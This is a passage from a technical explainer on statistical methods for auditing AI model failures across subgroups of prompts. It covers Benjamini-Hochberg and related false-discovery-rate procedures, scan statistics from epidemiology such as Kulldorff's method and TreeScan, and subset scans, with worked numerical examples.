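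Benjamini-Yekutieli does worse here than Holm's rule, even though Holm's guarantee is stronger and also holds under any dependence between the p-values. Benjamini-Yekutieli is more useful for long lists with many real problems. With 200 subgroups, its threshold for the 40th p-value is almost seven times Bonferroni's, while Holm's is only about a quarter higher than Bonferroni's. The evaluator has to choose between the two rules before seeing the p-values, because picking whichever one flags more subgroups would void both guarantees.

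### Why the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works

Suppose the evaluator flags every subgroup with a p-value of at most t. A sound subgroup passes this cutoff with probability at most t, so chance produces at most m × t false flags on average. If R subgroups pass, the share of false flags is roughly

m × t / R

This estimate tends to be too high because it treats all m subgroups as sound. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, describe BH as using the highest cutoff at which the estimate is at most q.

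In the example, a cutoff of 0.012 gives 10 × 0.012 = 0.12 expected false flags among three flagged subgroups, or 4%. At 0.042 the estimate is 0.42/4, or 10.5%, which is too high. At 0.046 it falls to 0.46/5, or 9.2%, and at 0.074 it rises to 12.3%. The highest acceptable cutoff is therefore 0.046.

This is why BH flags the fourth subgroup, although its p-value of 0.042 is above its own threshold of 0.04. Raising the cutoff from 0.042 to 0.046 adds one flag but only 0.04 expected false flags, which brings the estimated share of false flags back under 10%. Flagging the fifth subgroup but not the fourth would favor weaker evidence over stronger. Holm's rule starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold, whereas BH can start from the largest and stop at the first one that meets its threshold.

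The estimate alone doesn't prove that BH works, because the cutoff depends on the data, but the proof for independent tests is short. If we hold every p-value fixed except that of one sound subgroup, the fixed values determine the total number of flags, k, that there will be if that subgroup is flagged. BH flags it exactly when its p-value is at most kq/m, which happens with probability kq/m. It then accounts for 1/k of the flags, so its expected share of the flags is q/m, whatever k is. Adding up these shares for the m₀ sound subgroups gives a false discovery rate of q × m₀/m. Whole-number counts of failures often make a test stricter than its nominal level, but Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that for independent tests this can only lower the false discovery rate.

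The guarantee is an average over many audits and applies to the flags as a set, so it does not give each flag a 90% chance of being correct. The flag for the subgroup with a p-value of 0.001 is much more likely to be correct than the flag for the one with 0.046. If no subgroup has a raised failure rate, every flag is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, so BH at 10% produces any flags in at most 10% of audits.

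Benjamini and Yekutieli illustrate the gain in power with a study of children exposed to low levels of lead, which compared 35 outcomes such as teachers' ratings, intelligence scores and reaction times. At the 5% level, Hochberg's rule, which uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value, detected harm in two outcomes, while BH detected it in nine.

Critics of the lead study had also argued about whether its three groups of outcomes should count as one list or three. With three separate lists, Hochberg's rule flagged harm in six outcomes instead of two, while BH again flagged nine. Evaluators face the same choice when they test languages, topics and types of user. If each of three lists has a 5% family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false flag across them can be up to 15%. Controlling the false discovery rate in each list also controls it in the combined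 list, but according to Benjamini and Yekutieli only if each list is large and includes some real problems.

### When subgroups overlap

Subgroups on a real list usually overlap, as Swahili prompts and medical prompts do, and their observed failure rates are then correlated. If failures are independent and equally likely on every prompt, two subgroups with n₁ and n₂ prompts, of which s are in both, have observed failure rates with a correlation of

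s / √(n₁ × n₂)

When 833 prompts are in Swahili, 500 are medical, and 42 are both, the correlation is only 0.07. The correlation is 0.71 for a subgroup and a randomly chosen half of it.

The short proof above doesn't work for correlated tests, because the other p-values carry information about the one in question. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH remains valid under *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). Roughly, a higher p-value for a sound subgroup must never make high p-values for other subgroups less likely. For one-sided tests based on normally distributed statistics, PRDS holds if no sound subgroup's statistic is negatively correlated with any other subgroup's. The statistics of subgroups with raised failure rates can be correlated with each other in any way.

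When each response either passes or fails, overlap between subgroups creates only positive correlations between their observed failure rates. A failure on a shared prompt raises both rates, and a pass lowers both. With numerical scores, a shared response can move the two averages in opposite directions. For example, if one subgroup's average safety score is 60 and another's is 80, a shared response with a score of 70 raises the first average and lowers the second.

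The choice of reference rate can also introduce negative correlations. Suppose the evaluator compares ten non-overlapping subgroups of equal size with the overall failure rate in the same data. If one subgroup has extra failures by chance, the overall rate rises and the other nine look slightly better. If all ten have the same true failure rate, each pair of observed excesses has a correlation of −1/9. Comparing each subgroup with the prompts outside it has a similar effect. A fixed limit avoids this problem. A reference rate from a separate sample, such as the previous model's responses, also avoids it, because any error in that rate shifts all the comparisons in the same direction.

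Negative correlations can make BH exceed its stated rate, but it isn't clear by how much in an ordinary audit. In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lei (2026) constructed one-sided tests for which BH at 10% has a false discovery rate above 15%. The number of tests is very large, and the subgroups without raised failure rates are positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the truly raised ones. Lei also showed that BH can fail at every level for two-sided normal tests, which look for failure rates that are either too high or too low, although many statisticians had conjectured that it always works for them. At a target of 10%, the false discovery rate can be above 12%. Lei chose these cases to be unfavorable, but nobody has proved that they are the worst possible. For two negatively correlated tests with no real effects,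 Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the excess as very small at the usual levels.

Without any assumption about dependence, the false discovery rate of BH could be as high as q multiplied by the Benjamini-Yekutieli divisor. The divisor comes from splitting the range of p-values from 0 to q into m equal bands. A sound subgroup's p-value falls in the jth band with probability q/m. BH can flag it there only if there are at least j flags in total, so it accounts for at most 1/j of them. Summing over the bands gives at most (q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) for each sound subgroup, and there are at most m of these, so the total is at most q × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). At a target of 10%, this ceiling is 29% for ten subgroups and 59% for 200. Reaching it would require a joint distribution that Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice."

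For pass-or-fail outcomes and a fixed reference rate, BH is a sound choice even when the subgroups overlap. For numerical scores, two-sided tests or a reference rate estimated from the same data, BH will probably still keep the false discovery rate close to its target, but an evaluator who needs a guarantee should use Benjamini-Yekutieli or Holm. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) reports that Goeman has constructed a version of BH for positive dependence that never flags fewer subgroups than BH and sometimes flags more.

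Correlation also makes the share of flags that are false more variable, and no correction removes this effect. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) summarizes a large body of research on weakly dependent tests, which found this added variability but very little change in the average share. One audit may therefore have no false flags while another with the same design has many.

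### Testing for more than a tolerable excess

Cherian and Candès combined these ideas in a method for auditing any model whose outputs can be scored. For each subgroup, the null hypothesis is that the average score exceeds the reference by no more than a chosen tolerance. To obtain p-values, they use the bootstrap:

1. Draw n records at random, with replacement, from the n records in the audit.
2. Recalculate every subgroup's excess, and the reference too if it comes from the same data.
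3. Repeat this several hundred times, and record how far each subgroup's excess moves from its original value.
4. Estimate the standard error s of each excess from the median size of these movements.
5. Calculate p = 1 − Φ((observed excess − tolerance)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.
6. Apply BH to the p-values.

Step 4 should divide the median by Φ⁻¹(3/4), which is 0.674, because half of all values in a bell curve lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the center. The published algorithm has Φ(3/4) instead, which is 0.773. Implementing it as printed makes s about 13% too small and raises too many flags.

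Suppose a model fails on 24 of 300 Swahili prompts (8%), the fixed reference rate is 2%, and the evaluator tolerates an excess of two percentage points. The standard error is about 1.57 points, so the observed excess of six points is 2.55 standard errors above the tolerance, and the p-value is 0.005. With no tolerance, the p-value would be 0.00006. Because the outcome here is a count of failures and the reference is fixed, an exact binomial test against a 4% failure rate (the reference plus the tolerance) is simpler than the bootstrap, and it gives a p-value of 0.001. The bootstrap is more useful when the outcome is a score or the reference comes from the same data.

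Cherian and Candès proved that the method controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the reference is known in advance and either the subgroups don't overlap or the outcome is pass-or-fail. Each subgroup must also keep a minimum share of the data, and its outcomes must vary. The last condition can be hard to meet in safety evaluations, where a small subgroup may contain no failures. They expect the method to work more widely, for example with an estimated reference, but their evidence for this comes from simulations.

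Those simulations used Folktables, a package of US census survey data. Cherian and Candès trained simple models on data from 1,000 Californians to predict income, then audited them on 89 subgroups defined by age, race and gender. They repeated each audit 1,000 times with samples of 100 to 3,200 people, aiming for a false discovery rate of 10%.

| Flag raised when the subgroup's | Within the proven conditions? | Measured false discovery rate |
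|---|---|---|
| Error rate exceeds a fixed 50% | Yes | 1.4% to 4.5% |
| Error rate exceeds the average | No | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Mean squared error exceeds the average | No | 0% to 0.2% |

The rates are far below 10% because most sound subgroups were well below the reference. Safety audits should often benefit in the same way. However, the results don't include power. The low rates show that the method is cautious, but not that it finds many of the failing subgroups, since a method that never flagged anything would have a false discovery rate of zero.

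Among African-American defendants, Cherian and Candès's COMPAS audit flagged high false positive rates mainly for younger people. It also flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25, which suggests that age, as well as race, was an important part of the disparity. The paper reports 58 subgroups in its overview but 48 in its flagging results, and does not explain the difference. The threshold for the smallest p-value would be 0.0017 with 58 subgroups and 0.0021 with 48, so the discrepancy could change only borderline flags.

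The same paper also looked for subgroups in which a "high risk" label was less informative, meaning that the reoffending rate among people with that label was at least five percentage points lower. It flagged only three: women, women under 25, and white women under 25.

### Replacing the bootstrap

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tolerance and BH but calculates the p-values without resampling. The method starts with equal weights on all records and finds the smallest adjustment to them that would bring the subgroup's weighted excess down to the tolerance. A statistic T measures the size of this adjustment. If the observed excess is already within the tolerance, T is zero and there is no evidence for a flag. Otherwise, the p-value is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds T. The probability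 is halved because, when the true excess equals the tolerance, the observed excess falls below the tolerance about half the time.

The main tests of the method were of confidence regions for the disparities in all subgroups at once, which an auditor can use to certify that a model treats the subgroups acceptably. With 2,000 to 8,000 records and two to ten separate subgroups, the method's regions, designed to contain the true values 95% of the time, did so in 94% to 95% of simulations, compared with 89% to 93% for bootstrap regions. For ten subgroups and 4,000 records, 2,000 simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with the new method, and just over two seconds with a simplified version that has an explicit formula. With ten subgroups and 2,000 records, the simplified version was less accurate, and its regions contained the true values in about 91% of simulations. Speed matters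 for large simulations but much less for a single audit, since the COMPAS audit by Cherian and Candès took under half a second.

There is less evidence on flagging. Tang and colleagues simulated only two subgroups, which did not overlap, and measured false discovery rates of at most 1.6%. Their proof also covers only non-overlapping subgroups, so it is narrower than Cherian and Candès's. Tang and colleagues do not prove that BH works with overlapping subgroups, but it should for pass-or-fail outcomes, because in large samples both methods base their p-values on the same observed excess.

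They also audited COMPAS, with a tolerance of one percentage point. When they compared subgroups with white defendants, they flagged only African-American men under 25, for whom a "high risk" label was more often correct. When they compared subgroups with the average, they flagged women under 25 and white people over 45 because the label was less often correct, although the paper's abstract mentions white women instead. Women under 25 are the only subgroup that both papers flagged for a less informative label. A smaller tolerance should produce more flags, so it can't explain why women as a whole no longer appear. The two audits probably differed in their records, subgroups or error levels, any of which can change which subgroups are flagged.

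### Nested flags

The three subgroups that Cherian and Candès flagged for less informative labels overlap. White women under 25 belong to all three, and a large enough disparity among them could produce all three flags, so the flags aren't evidence of three separate problems. Each flag can be correct as a claim about its subgroup's average, but the flags don't show how far the problem extends.

Suppose a model fails on 14 of 100 prompts from women under 25 and on 6 of 300 prompts from older women. The failure rate for all women is then 5%, well above a reference rate of 2%, and the audit flags both "women" and "women under 25". But the rate for older women is exactly 2%, so the two flags reflect one problem, which affects young women. If the rate for older women were also raised, the problem would be better described as affecting women in general. An evaluator can distinguish these cases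 by checking the rest of the larger subgroup (here, older women), but that comparison counts as a test only if it was on the list in advance.

Katsevich and colleagues show that running BH and then reporting only the most specific flags can break BH's guarantee. In their illustration, BH makes six flags, one of them false. Keeping only the most specific ones leaves three, including the false one, so the false share doubles from one sixth to one third. The three discarded flags were true, and BH's cutoff was looser because of them.

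Their solution, Focused BH, divides the expected number of false flags by the number of flags that remain after this filtering. In the example with ten p-values, suppose four of them are 0.001 for Swahili prompts, 0.012 for Swahili medical prompts, 0.008 for women and 0.046 for women under 25. At a cutoff of 0.046, BH flags five subgroups, but only three remain after filtering, so the estimated false share is 0.46/3, or 15%. At 0.042, three still remain and the estimate is 0.42/3, or 14%. At 0.012, two remain and the estimate is 0.12/2, or 6%. Focused BH therefore reports two findings, Swahili medical prompts and women. The evidence isn't strong enough to narrow the second to women under 25.

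Katsevich and colleagues proved that this works under positive dependence when each subgroup has at most one direct parent on the list. Combinations of attributes often have more than one. White women under 25, for example, belong to both "women under 25" and "white women." For such lists, the filter is proven to work only when the tests are independent, and tests of nested subgroups never are. Katsevich and colleagues offer a different filter for these lists and a stricter procedure for arbitrary dependence. Holm's rule is simpler for an evaluator who wants to shorten the list of flagged subgroups afterward, because if the full list has no false flags, no selection from it can have any.

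## Scanning for the worst cluster of failures

Testing a fixed list of subgroups reveals a problem only if the failing prompts roughly match one of them. For example, a model might fail on questions about suddenly stopping a medicine, but if the audit divides those questions among pregnancy, addiction and mental health, each category may contain too few of them to be flagged. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count cases by county, because the people who drink from one contaminated well may live in three different counties.

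Early methods for finding disease clusters raised many false alarms, as Abolhassani and Prates (2021) describe in *An up-to-date review of scan statistics*. A 1959 study of brain tumors tested each city separately without correcting for the number of cities. A 1987 method drew circles of increasing size around every point of a grid and plotted each significant one, so it showed clusters even when cases were scattered at random. *Spatial disease clusters* (Kulldorff and Nagarwalla, 1995) kept the circles but tested only the one with the highest score. That highest score is the *scan statistic*, and Kulldorff gave the method its standard form in 1997. The method is still in routine use, and the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR, 2025) has a tutorial on exploring unusual patterns of cancer with SaTScan, the free software for it.

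### Scoring a window

A *window* is a set of neighboring locations or, in an audit, of similar prompts. According to *Spatial scan statistics for matched case-control data* (Jung, 2019), analysts usually build windows by starting at each location in turn and adding its nearest neighbors one at a time, typically until the window holds half the population.

Each window's score measures how much better two failure rates, one inside the window and one outside, explain the data than a single rate. For outcomes that are either pass or fail, Kulldorff's 1997 formula for the log-likelihood ratio is

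LLR(z) = c ln(c/n) + (n − c) ln((n − c)/n) + (C − c) ln((C − c)/(N − n)) + (N − n − C + c) ln((N − n − C + c)/(N − n)) − C ln(C/N) − (N − C) ln((N − C)/N)

Here z is the window, n is the number of prompts in it, c is the number of those that fail, N and C are the same counts for the whole audit, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first four terms give the log-probability of the data under the best-fitting pair of rates, and the last two subtract the log-probability under the best single rate. The score is zero if the failure rate is no higher inside the window than outside.

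The invented audit again has 200 failures in 10,000 prompts but, for now, no medication problem. One window has 300 prompts and 18 failures, a rate of 6%. The first four terms add up to −972.0 and the last two to +980.4, so the score is 8.4. This means the data are about 4,500 times as probable with the best pair of rates as with the best single rate.

The score makes windows of very different sizes comparable.

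| Prompts in window | Failures | Failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 8.4 |
| 300 | 18 | 6% | 8.4 |
| 5,000 | 129 | 2.6% | 8.7 |

Ranking windows by failure rate would favor tiny ones, since a window whose only prompt fails has a rate of 100%, while ranking them by number of failures would favor huge ones.

### Accounting for the whole search

If the evaluator had chosen this window in advance, a score of 8.4 would be very strong evidence. In large samples, it means the result is roughly √(2 × 8.4), or 4.1, standard deviations above expectation, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.00002. But the evaluator found the window by searching. Suppose the search picked 1,000 prompts at random as centers and took the nearest 50, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 prompts to each, for a total of 5,000 windows. Bonferroni's rule multiplies the p-value by 5,000, which gives about 0.10. An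 exact calculation with the total fixed at 200 failures gives a slightly higher p-value of 0.00003 and a Bonferroni bound of about 0.16. Neither corrected value is low enough to flag the window at the 5% level.

Bonferroni's rule is too strict here because the windows overlap. Two windows that share 290 of their 300 prompts will have nearly the same score, yet the rule counts them as two separate chances of a false alarm. Kulldorff's method simulates the search instead:

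1. Keep the prompts, the windows and the total of 200 failures as they are, but assign the failures to prompts at random.
2. Score all 5,000 windows and record only the highest score.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Count the simulated maxima that are at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

If 30 of the 999 simulated audits had a maximum of 8.4 or more, the p-value would be 31/1,000, or 0.031, and the evaluator would flag the cluster.

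The evaluator has to compare the real window's score with the simulated maxima because that score was itself the highest of 5,000. If the maximum exceeds some threshold in 5% of audits with no cluster, no window exceeds it in the other 95%, so the family-wise error rate of the whole search is 5%. This holds however much the windows overlap, since the simulated audits contain the same windows. Searching more windows raises the simulated maxima, so a real cluster needs a higher score to be detected. However, the evaluator has to choose the windows without looking at the failures and include every window searched in the simulation.

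*Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* (Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff, 2010) explains why the test is exact even with few simulations. If there is no cluster, the real audit and the simulated ones come from the same random process, so the real maximum is equally likely to have any rank. With 19 simulations, it ranks first out of 20 exactly 5% of the time. More simulations increase the test's power but are not needed for it to be valid.

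The p-value can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of simulations plus one, or 0.001 with 999. This is a problem for anyone who scans repeatedly. Daily scans of a deployed model's traffic at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about every 20 days, and limiting them to one a year requires a level of 0.0027. Abrams and colleagues therefore fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for maxima, to the simulated scores. If these have mean m and standard deviation s, the p-value for a score x is

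p = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), with β = s√6/π and μ = m − 0.5772β

If the simulated maximum scores have a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 1.25, a Gumbel curve fitted to them gives a p-value of 0.031 for a score of 8.4 and about 0.0001 for a score of 14. The lowest p-value that 999 simulations can give directly is 0.001. Abrams and colleagues tested the method on a map of 245 counties in the northeastern United States, comparing its p-values with those from 100 million simulated data sets. Gumbel curves fitted to 999 maxima gave false alarm rates centered on the intended levels, while normal, lognormal and gamma curves gave p-values that were too small.

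### From maps to prompts

The evaluator embeds the prompts but not the responses, and uses distances between embeddings in place of distances on a map. Each window consists of a center and its nearest neighbors. The scan can then find a cluster that doesn't match any named category.

Abolhassani and Prates report that scans tend to find clusters where the map has many small districts, as in cities, and have less power to detect them in the countryside. Scans of prompts should similarly favor topics with many prompts. If a benchmark contains 2,000 prompts about hacking and 50 about eating disorders, choosing centers at random from the prompts puts 40 times as many windows around hacking. Spreading the centers evenly over topics would reduce this imbalance.

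A risk taxonomy provides windows that already have names. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) introduced Kulldorff's method for such hierarchies. The method treats every branch as a window, from single categories (leaves) to the broadest headings. It scores each branch and compares the highest score with simulated maxima, as before.

Suppose that a heading for financial crime covers six categories, each with 50 prompts and three failures. Each category scores only 1.3, and three or more failures in 50 prompts would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The whole heading has 18 failures in 300 prompts and scores 8.4, so the scan would report the heading rather than any one category. If all 18 failures were in one category, that category would score about 39, and the scan would report it instead. The scan uses the data to choose the level of detail and corrects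 for that choice. An evaluator with a fixed list would have to guess the right level in advance or test both.

Drug safety researchers apply the method, under the name TreeScan, to trees of medical diagnoses. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving, as an example of a leaf, and diseases of the digestive system as one of the largest branches. A side effect may show up in one precise diagnosis or thinly across many related ones, and researchers rarely know which to expect. The version in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives a branch G the score

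c_G ln(c_G/x_G) + (C − c_G) ln((C − c_G)/(X − x_G))

where c_G is the number of adverse events in the branch among patients who took the drug, x_G is the number among patients who took any drug, and C and X are the totals for the whole tree. This is a simpler relative of the formula for passes and failures. Applied to the 300 prompts, and after subtracting C ln(C/X), it gives 8.2 instead of 8.4.

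Kulldorff, Dashevsky and colleagues (2013) brought the method to drug safety in *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic*. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 studies using the method had been published by May 2025, including 16 on vaccines and 10 on drugs. Some used large US government systems, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Vaccine Safety Datalink and the Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel. Thirty-three of the 44 reported significant adverse events. Researchers in this field treat such findings as candidates for further study, because patients who take a drug may differ from those who don't in ways the scan can't detect.

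Many vaccine studies reduce this problem by comparing people with themselves. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* explains that the *tree-temporal* scan compares the number of diagnoses in a period of possible risk after vaccination with the number in another period for the same people. This removes the influence of traits that don't change over time. The scan searches over periods as well as branches, so researchers don't have to know in advance how soon a side effect appears. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* (Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues, 2024) extended such scans from health records to two large trials.

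An evaluator can use the same idea to compare two versions of a model on the same prompts. Only prompts on which exactly one version fails are informative. The scan looks for a branch where the new version accounts for an unusually large share of these failures, and the simulation randomly swaps the two versions' results on each prompt. Hard prompts can't create a cluster just by being hard, because both versions received them.

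### What a significant cluster establishes

The p-value of 0.031 is evidence that the failure rate is not the same everywhere and that a cluster exists. The top window is the best estimate of the cluster's location, but the scan does not test whether each of the 300 prompts belongs to the cluster. According to Abolhassani and Prates, circular windows are too large or too small when the true cluster is irregular, and very few methods measure the uncertainty of a cluster's boundary.

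Jung's simulations show roughly how large these errors can be. The true cluster was 5 of Seoul's 25 districts, and Jung calculated accuracy only for scans that found a significant cluster. With 100 cases and 100 controls, the standard scan found between 56% and 72% of the true districts on average, and between 32% and 41% of the districts it reported lay outside the cluster. With 400 of each, it found 84% to 88% of the true districts, and 15% to 18% of those it reported lay outside the cluster. The cases and controls were matched in pairs, which the standard scan does not account for, so it might do better on unmatched data. Even so, an audit report should say that failures are concentrated around a certain kind of prompt, without claiming that they stop at the window's edge.

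The scan also ranks the windows below the top one, and analysts usually report those that do not overlap with it as *secondary clusters*. Zhang, Assunção and Kulldorff (2010) note in *Spatial Scan Statistics Adjusted for Multiple Clusters* that the p-values for secondary clusters tend to be too high, so the scan can miss real problems. One reason is that a strong top cluster raises the failure rate outside each secondary cluster.

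The medication prompts from the original audit show the effect. Their window has 50 failures in 250 prompts, scores about 80 and becomes the top cluster. The window with 18 failures in 300 prompts is now secondary, with a score of 8.4. If the evaluator removes the medication prompts and scans again, the overall failure rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the second window's score rises to 12.1. However, if the first window was too small, the medication failures left around its edge can show up in the new scan as a separate "cluster" when they are really part of the first.

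### When the simulation does not match reality

The simulation assumes that, when there is no cluster, responses fail independently and with equal probability. Model evaluations can violate either assumption.

Difficult prompts often resemble one another, so they end up in the same windows. A scan may then report that the model fails most on prompts that someone wrote to make models fail. The higher rate is real, but it isn't news. An evaluator who can estimate how many failures to expect in each window, perhaps from earlier models' results on the same prompts, can use a different score. For a window with c failures where B were expected, the *expectation-based Poisson* score is

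c ln(c/B) + B − c

when c is greater than B, and zero otherwise. With 18 failures and 6 expected, it is 7.8. If the prompts are hard enough that 12 failures were expected, it falls to 1.3. The expected numbers must not be too low, though. Li and colleagues cite a simulation study in which small samples with no background events led to too many false alarms. If an earlier model never failed in some category, its record suggests an expected count of zero, and a single failure by the new model then looks impossible.

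Repeated responses to the same prompt can produce false clusters. Suppose the audit's 10,000 responses come from 2,000 prompts with five responses each, and the model always gives the same verdict on a given prompt. If the true failure rate is 2%, a window of 60 prompts has a 3% chance of containing four or more failing prompts. But four failing prompts appear as 20 failures in 300 responses, with a score of 10.9 and a nominal p-value of about 0.000001. Across thousands of windows, a result like this is almost certain to occur. Keeping all the responses to a prompt together when shuffling corrects the problem. Ignoring some other kinds of dependence can reduce power instead of causing false alarms. When Jung's scan ignored the matching of cases and controls, it lost power, but its false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

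In *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, Neill (2009) measured how inaccurate the simulation can be. The data were four sets of daily counts by postal code from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania: emergency visits for respiratory complaints, and sales of cough and cold medicine, anti-fever medicine and thermometers. Neill ran twelve versions of the scan on each day's data, with no artificial outbreaks added, and counted the days with a p-value below 0.05. For emergency visits, the eight versions based on the Poisson distribution raised alarms on 5% to 7% of days, close to the intended 5%. For the sales data, the twelve versions raised alarms on 11% to 57% of days. Sales vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, and they depend on the season and the day of the week. Real outbreaks could explain some of the alarms, but they are unlikely to explain alarms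 on half of all days.

Neill sets the threshold from past data instead of simulation. The analyst runs the scan on each day of at least a year of past data, records each day's highest score, and chooses a threshold that those scores exceeded at the acceptable false alarm rate. For one false alarm a month, the threshold is the score exceeded on 3.3% of days. The past maxima reflect seasons, correlations and any other effects that the simulation omits.

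Neill then added artificial outbreaks to the data and compared the two approaches, setting the threshold for each to produce one false alarm a month. Kulldorff's scan took an average of 5.4 days to detect outbreaks in the cough and cold data when it used simulated p-values, and 2.6 days when it used the score directly. With simulated p-values, so many ordinary days had the lowest possible value that real outbreaks did not stand out. The Gumbel method removed most of this disadvantage, but it needed a p-value threshold of about 0.0000002, which nobody would have known to choose without historical data.

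The evidence comes from one county, three of the four data sets cover similar products in the same months, and the outbreaks were artificial. But the central finding depends little on the artificial outbreaks, because the false alarm rates come from real counts. A company that samples a deployed model's traffic every day could follow Neill's advice directly. For a single audit before release, the nearest substitute is earlier models' results on the same prompts. Those models may have had real clusters of failures, which would make the threshold too strict.

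The same study found that Kulldorff's score often misses outbreaks that affect every postal code. In the emergency data, it detected fewer than 40% of these outbreaks, while the expectation-based Poisson score detected all of them. Kulldorff's score compares the inside of a window with the outside, so, like any method that uses a relative reference rate, it misses a rise that is the same everywhere.

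### Comparing each region with its own past

*The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (Ali, Cauchois and Duchi, 2021) applies these ideas to machine-learning models that get worse after release. It gives one method for flagging several regions and another for locating the worst one.

The flagging method compares new results in each region with earlier results from the same region, so it does not flag a region that was always difficult. For each new example, it calculates the share of earlier errors that are larger than the error on that example. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so it serves as a p-value. The region's p-value is twice the average of these shares, and the doubling keeps it valid even if the examples are correlated. To control the false discovery rate over regions, the method then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure if the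 regions are separate, or the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure if they overlap.

When failures are rare, however, the averaging step leaves the test with almost no power. If a region's failure rate changes from f to r and ties in the ranking are broken at random, the region's p-value is about 1 + f − r. A rise from 2% to 6% gives a p-value of 0.96, and the rate would have to reach 97% to bring the p-value down to 0.05. Evaluators with pass-or-fail data should instead get the p-value from an exact test that compares the old and new failure counts.

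The locating method is a scan with a *size penalty*. It converts each new example's rank into a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above average on a bell curve. For a region R with |R| examples, Z_R is the sum of their Z-scores divided by √|R|. The method selects the region with the highest value of

Z_R − Kσ√(d × ln(en/max(|R|, d)))

where n is the number of examples, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, e is 2.718, K is a constant that the analyst must choose, and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complicated the collection of regions is. For circles on a map, d is 3.

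The penalty is necessary because a data set contains far more distinct small regions than large ones. The best of many small regions will have a high score by luck, and it can outscore a large region with a real problem. With 10,000 examples, circular regions, and K and σ equal to 1, the penalty is 4.5 for a region of 30 examples, 3.7 for 300 and 2.3 for 5,000. The 30-example region therefore needs a Z-score 2.3 points higher than the 5,000-example region to rank above it. Kulldorff's scan has no such penalty, so its simulated maxima come disproportionately from small windows, which raises the threshold that large windows must exceed.

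Ali and colleagues proved that the number of examples wrongly included or left out, as a share of the true region's size k, is at most on the order of

(dσ²/μ²) × ln(n/k) / k

where μ is the average rise in the Z-scores inside the region. Locating a region is thus easier when it is large, when the effect is strong and when the collection of regions is simple. They also proved that no method can do much better over a wide range of conditions. The proofs assume one bad region, covering at most half the data, and independent, normally distributed Z-scores. Scores derived from passes and rare failures are far from normal.

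Their experiments tested only the locating method. In one, they forecast COVID-19 rates in 3,140 US counties during 2021, using circles of neighboring counties as regions. In April the scan selected a region containing all of Michigan, where cases had suddenly risen, while picking the counties with the largest errors selected counties scattered across several states. Forecasts that used the selected regions were hardly better than a single national model's. With regions of up to a quarter of the counties, the median relative error was 0.786 at best, compared with 0.791 for the national model. Removing the size penalty made little difference, and with smaller regions it sometimes helped.

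A second experiment is closer to scanning prompts in an embedding. The model estimated wealth from satellite images of 23 countries, but its training data left out Cameroon, Ghana, Malawi and Zimbabwe. The scan searched the network's internal representations of the images for regions where the model did badly, without knowing each image's country. Ali and colleagues then added training data from the region it found. With regions of up to 30% of the data, the mean squared error for the four missing countries fell from 0.333 to 0.293. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen data reduced it to 0.323, and adding data similar to the worst individual errors reduced it to 0.326. The gains were much smaller on Amazon reviews, where accuracy for reviewers absent from the training data rose from 72.0% to at most 72.7%, compared with 72.3% for random data.

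These results suggest that the scan can find regions worth fixing, at least when a model has missed whole groups in training. They don't show how often the scan raises false alarms, because it always selects a region, even when the model has no weak spot. An evaluator who uses the penalized score should therefore repeat the search on shuffled data, as in Kulldorff's method, before reporting the region as a cluster.

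## Scanning combinations of prompt and user attributes

If every prompt is labeled by language, topic and type of user, an evaluator can scan combinations of these attributes instead of clusters. Each result comes with a description, such as medical questions in Swahili or Khmer. The evaluator still compares the highest score with the highest scores from simulations, but has to score far more combinations than clusters.

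In a *subset scan*, a subgroup can include any set of values for each attribute. An attribute with five values has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 such sets, including the set of all five, which is the same as ignoring the attribute. Four attributes with five values each therefore define 31⁴ = 923,521 subgroups, and a fifth attribute raises the number to about 29 million. If each attribute could take only one value or all of them, four attributes would define 6⁴ = 1,296 subgroups. The larger search is useful because it can pool related groups that are too small to test alone. For example, with 10,000 prompts, each exact combination of four values has only 16 prompts on average.

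The larger search reduces power only modestly, and computing time is the bigger obstacle. Suppose a subgroup has 300 prompts and the evaluator expects 6 failures. Under Bonferroni's rule at the 5% level, the evaluator needs to see 20 failures to flag the subgroup when searching 5,000 windows, and 24 when searching 923,521 subgroups.

### Scoring five sets instead of 31

*Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) introduced the *linear-time subset scanning* property. If a score has this property, the evaluator can sort an attribute's values by a priority and score only the top one, the top two, and so on. One of these sets is guaranteed to have the highest score of any subset, so for n values the evaluator scores n sets instead of 2ⁿ − 1.

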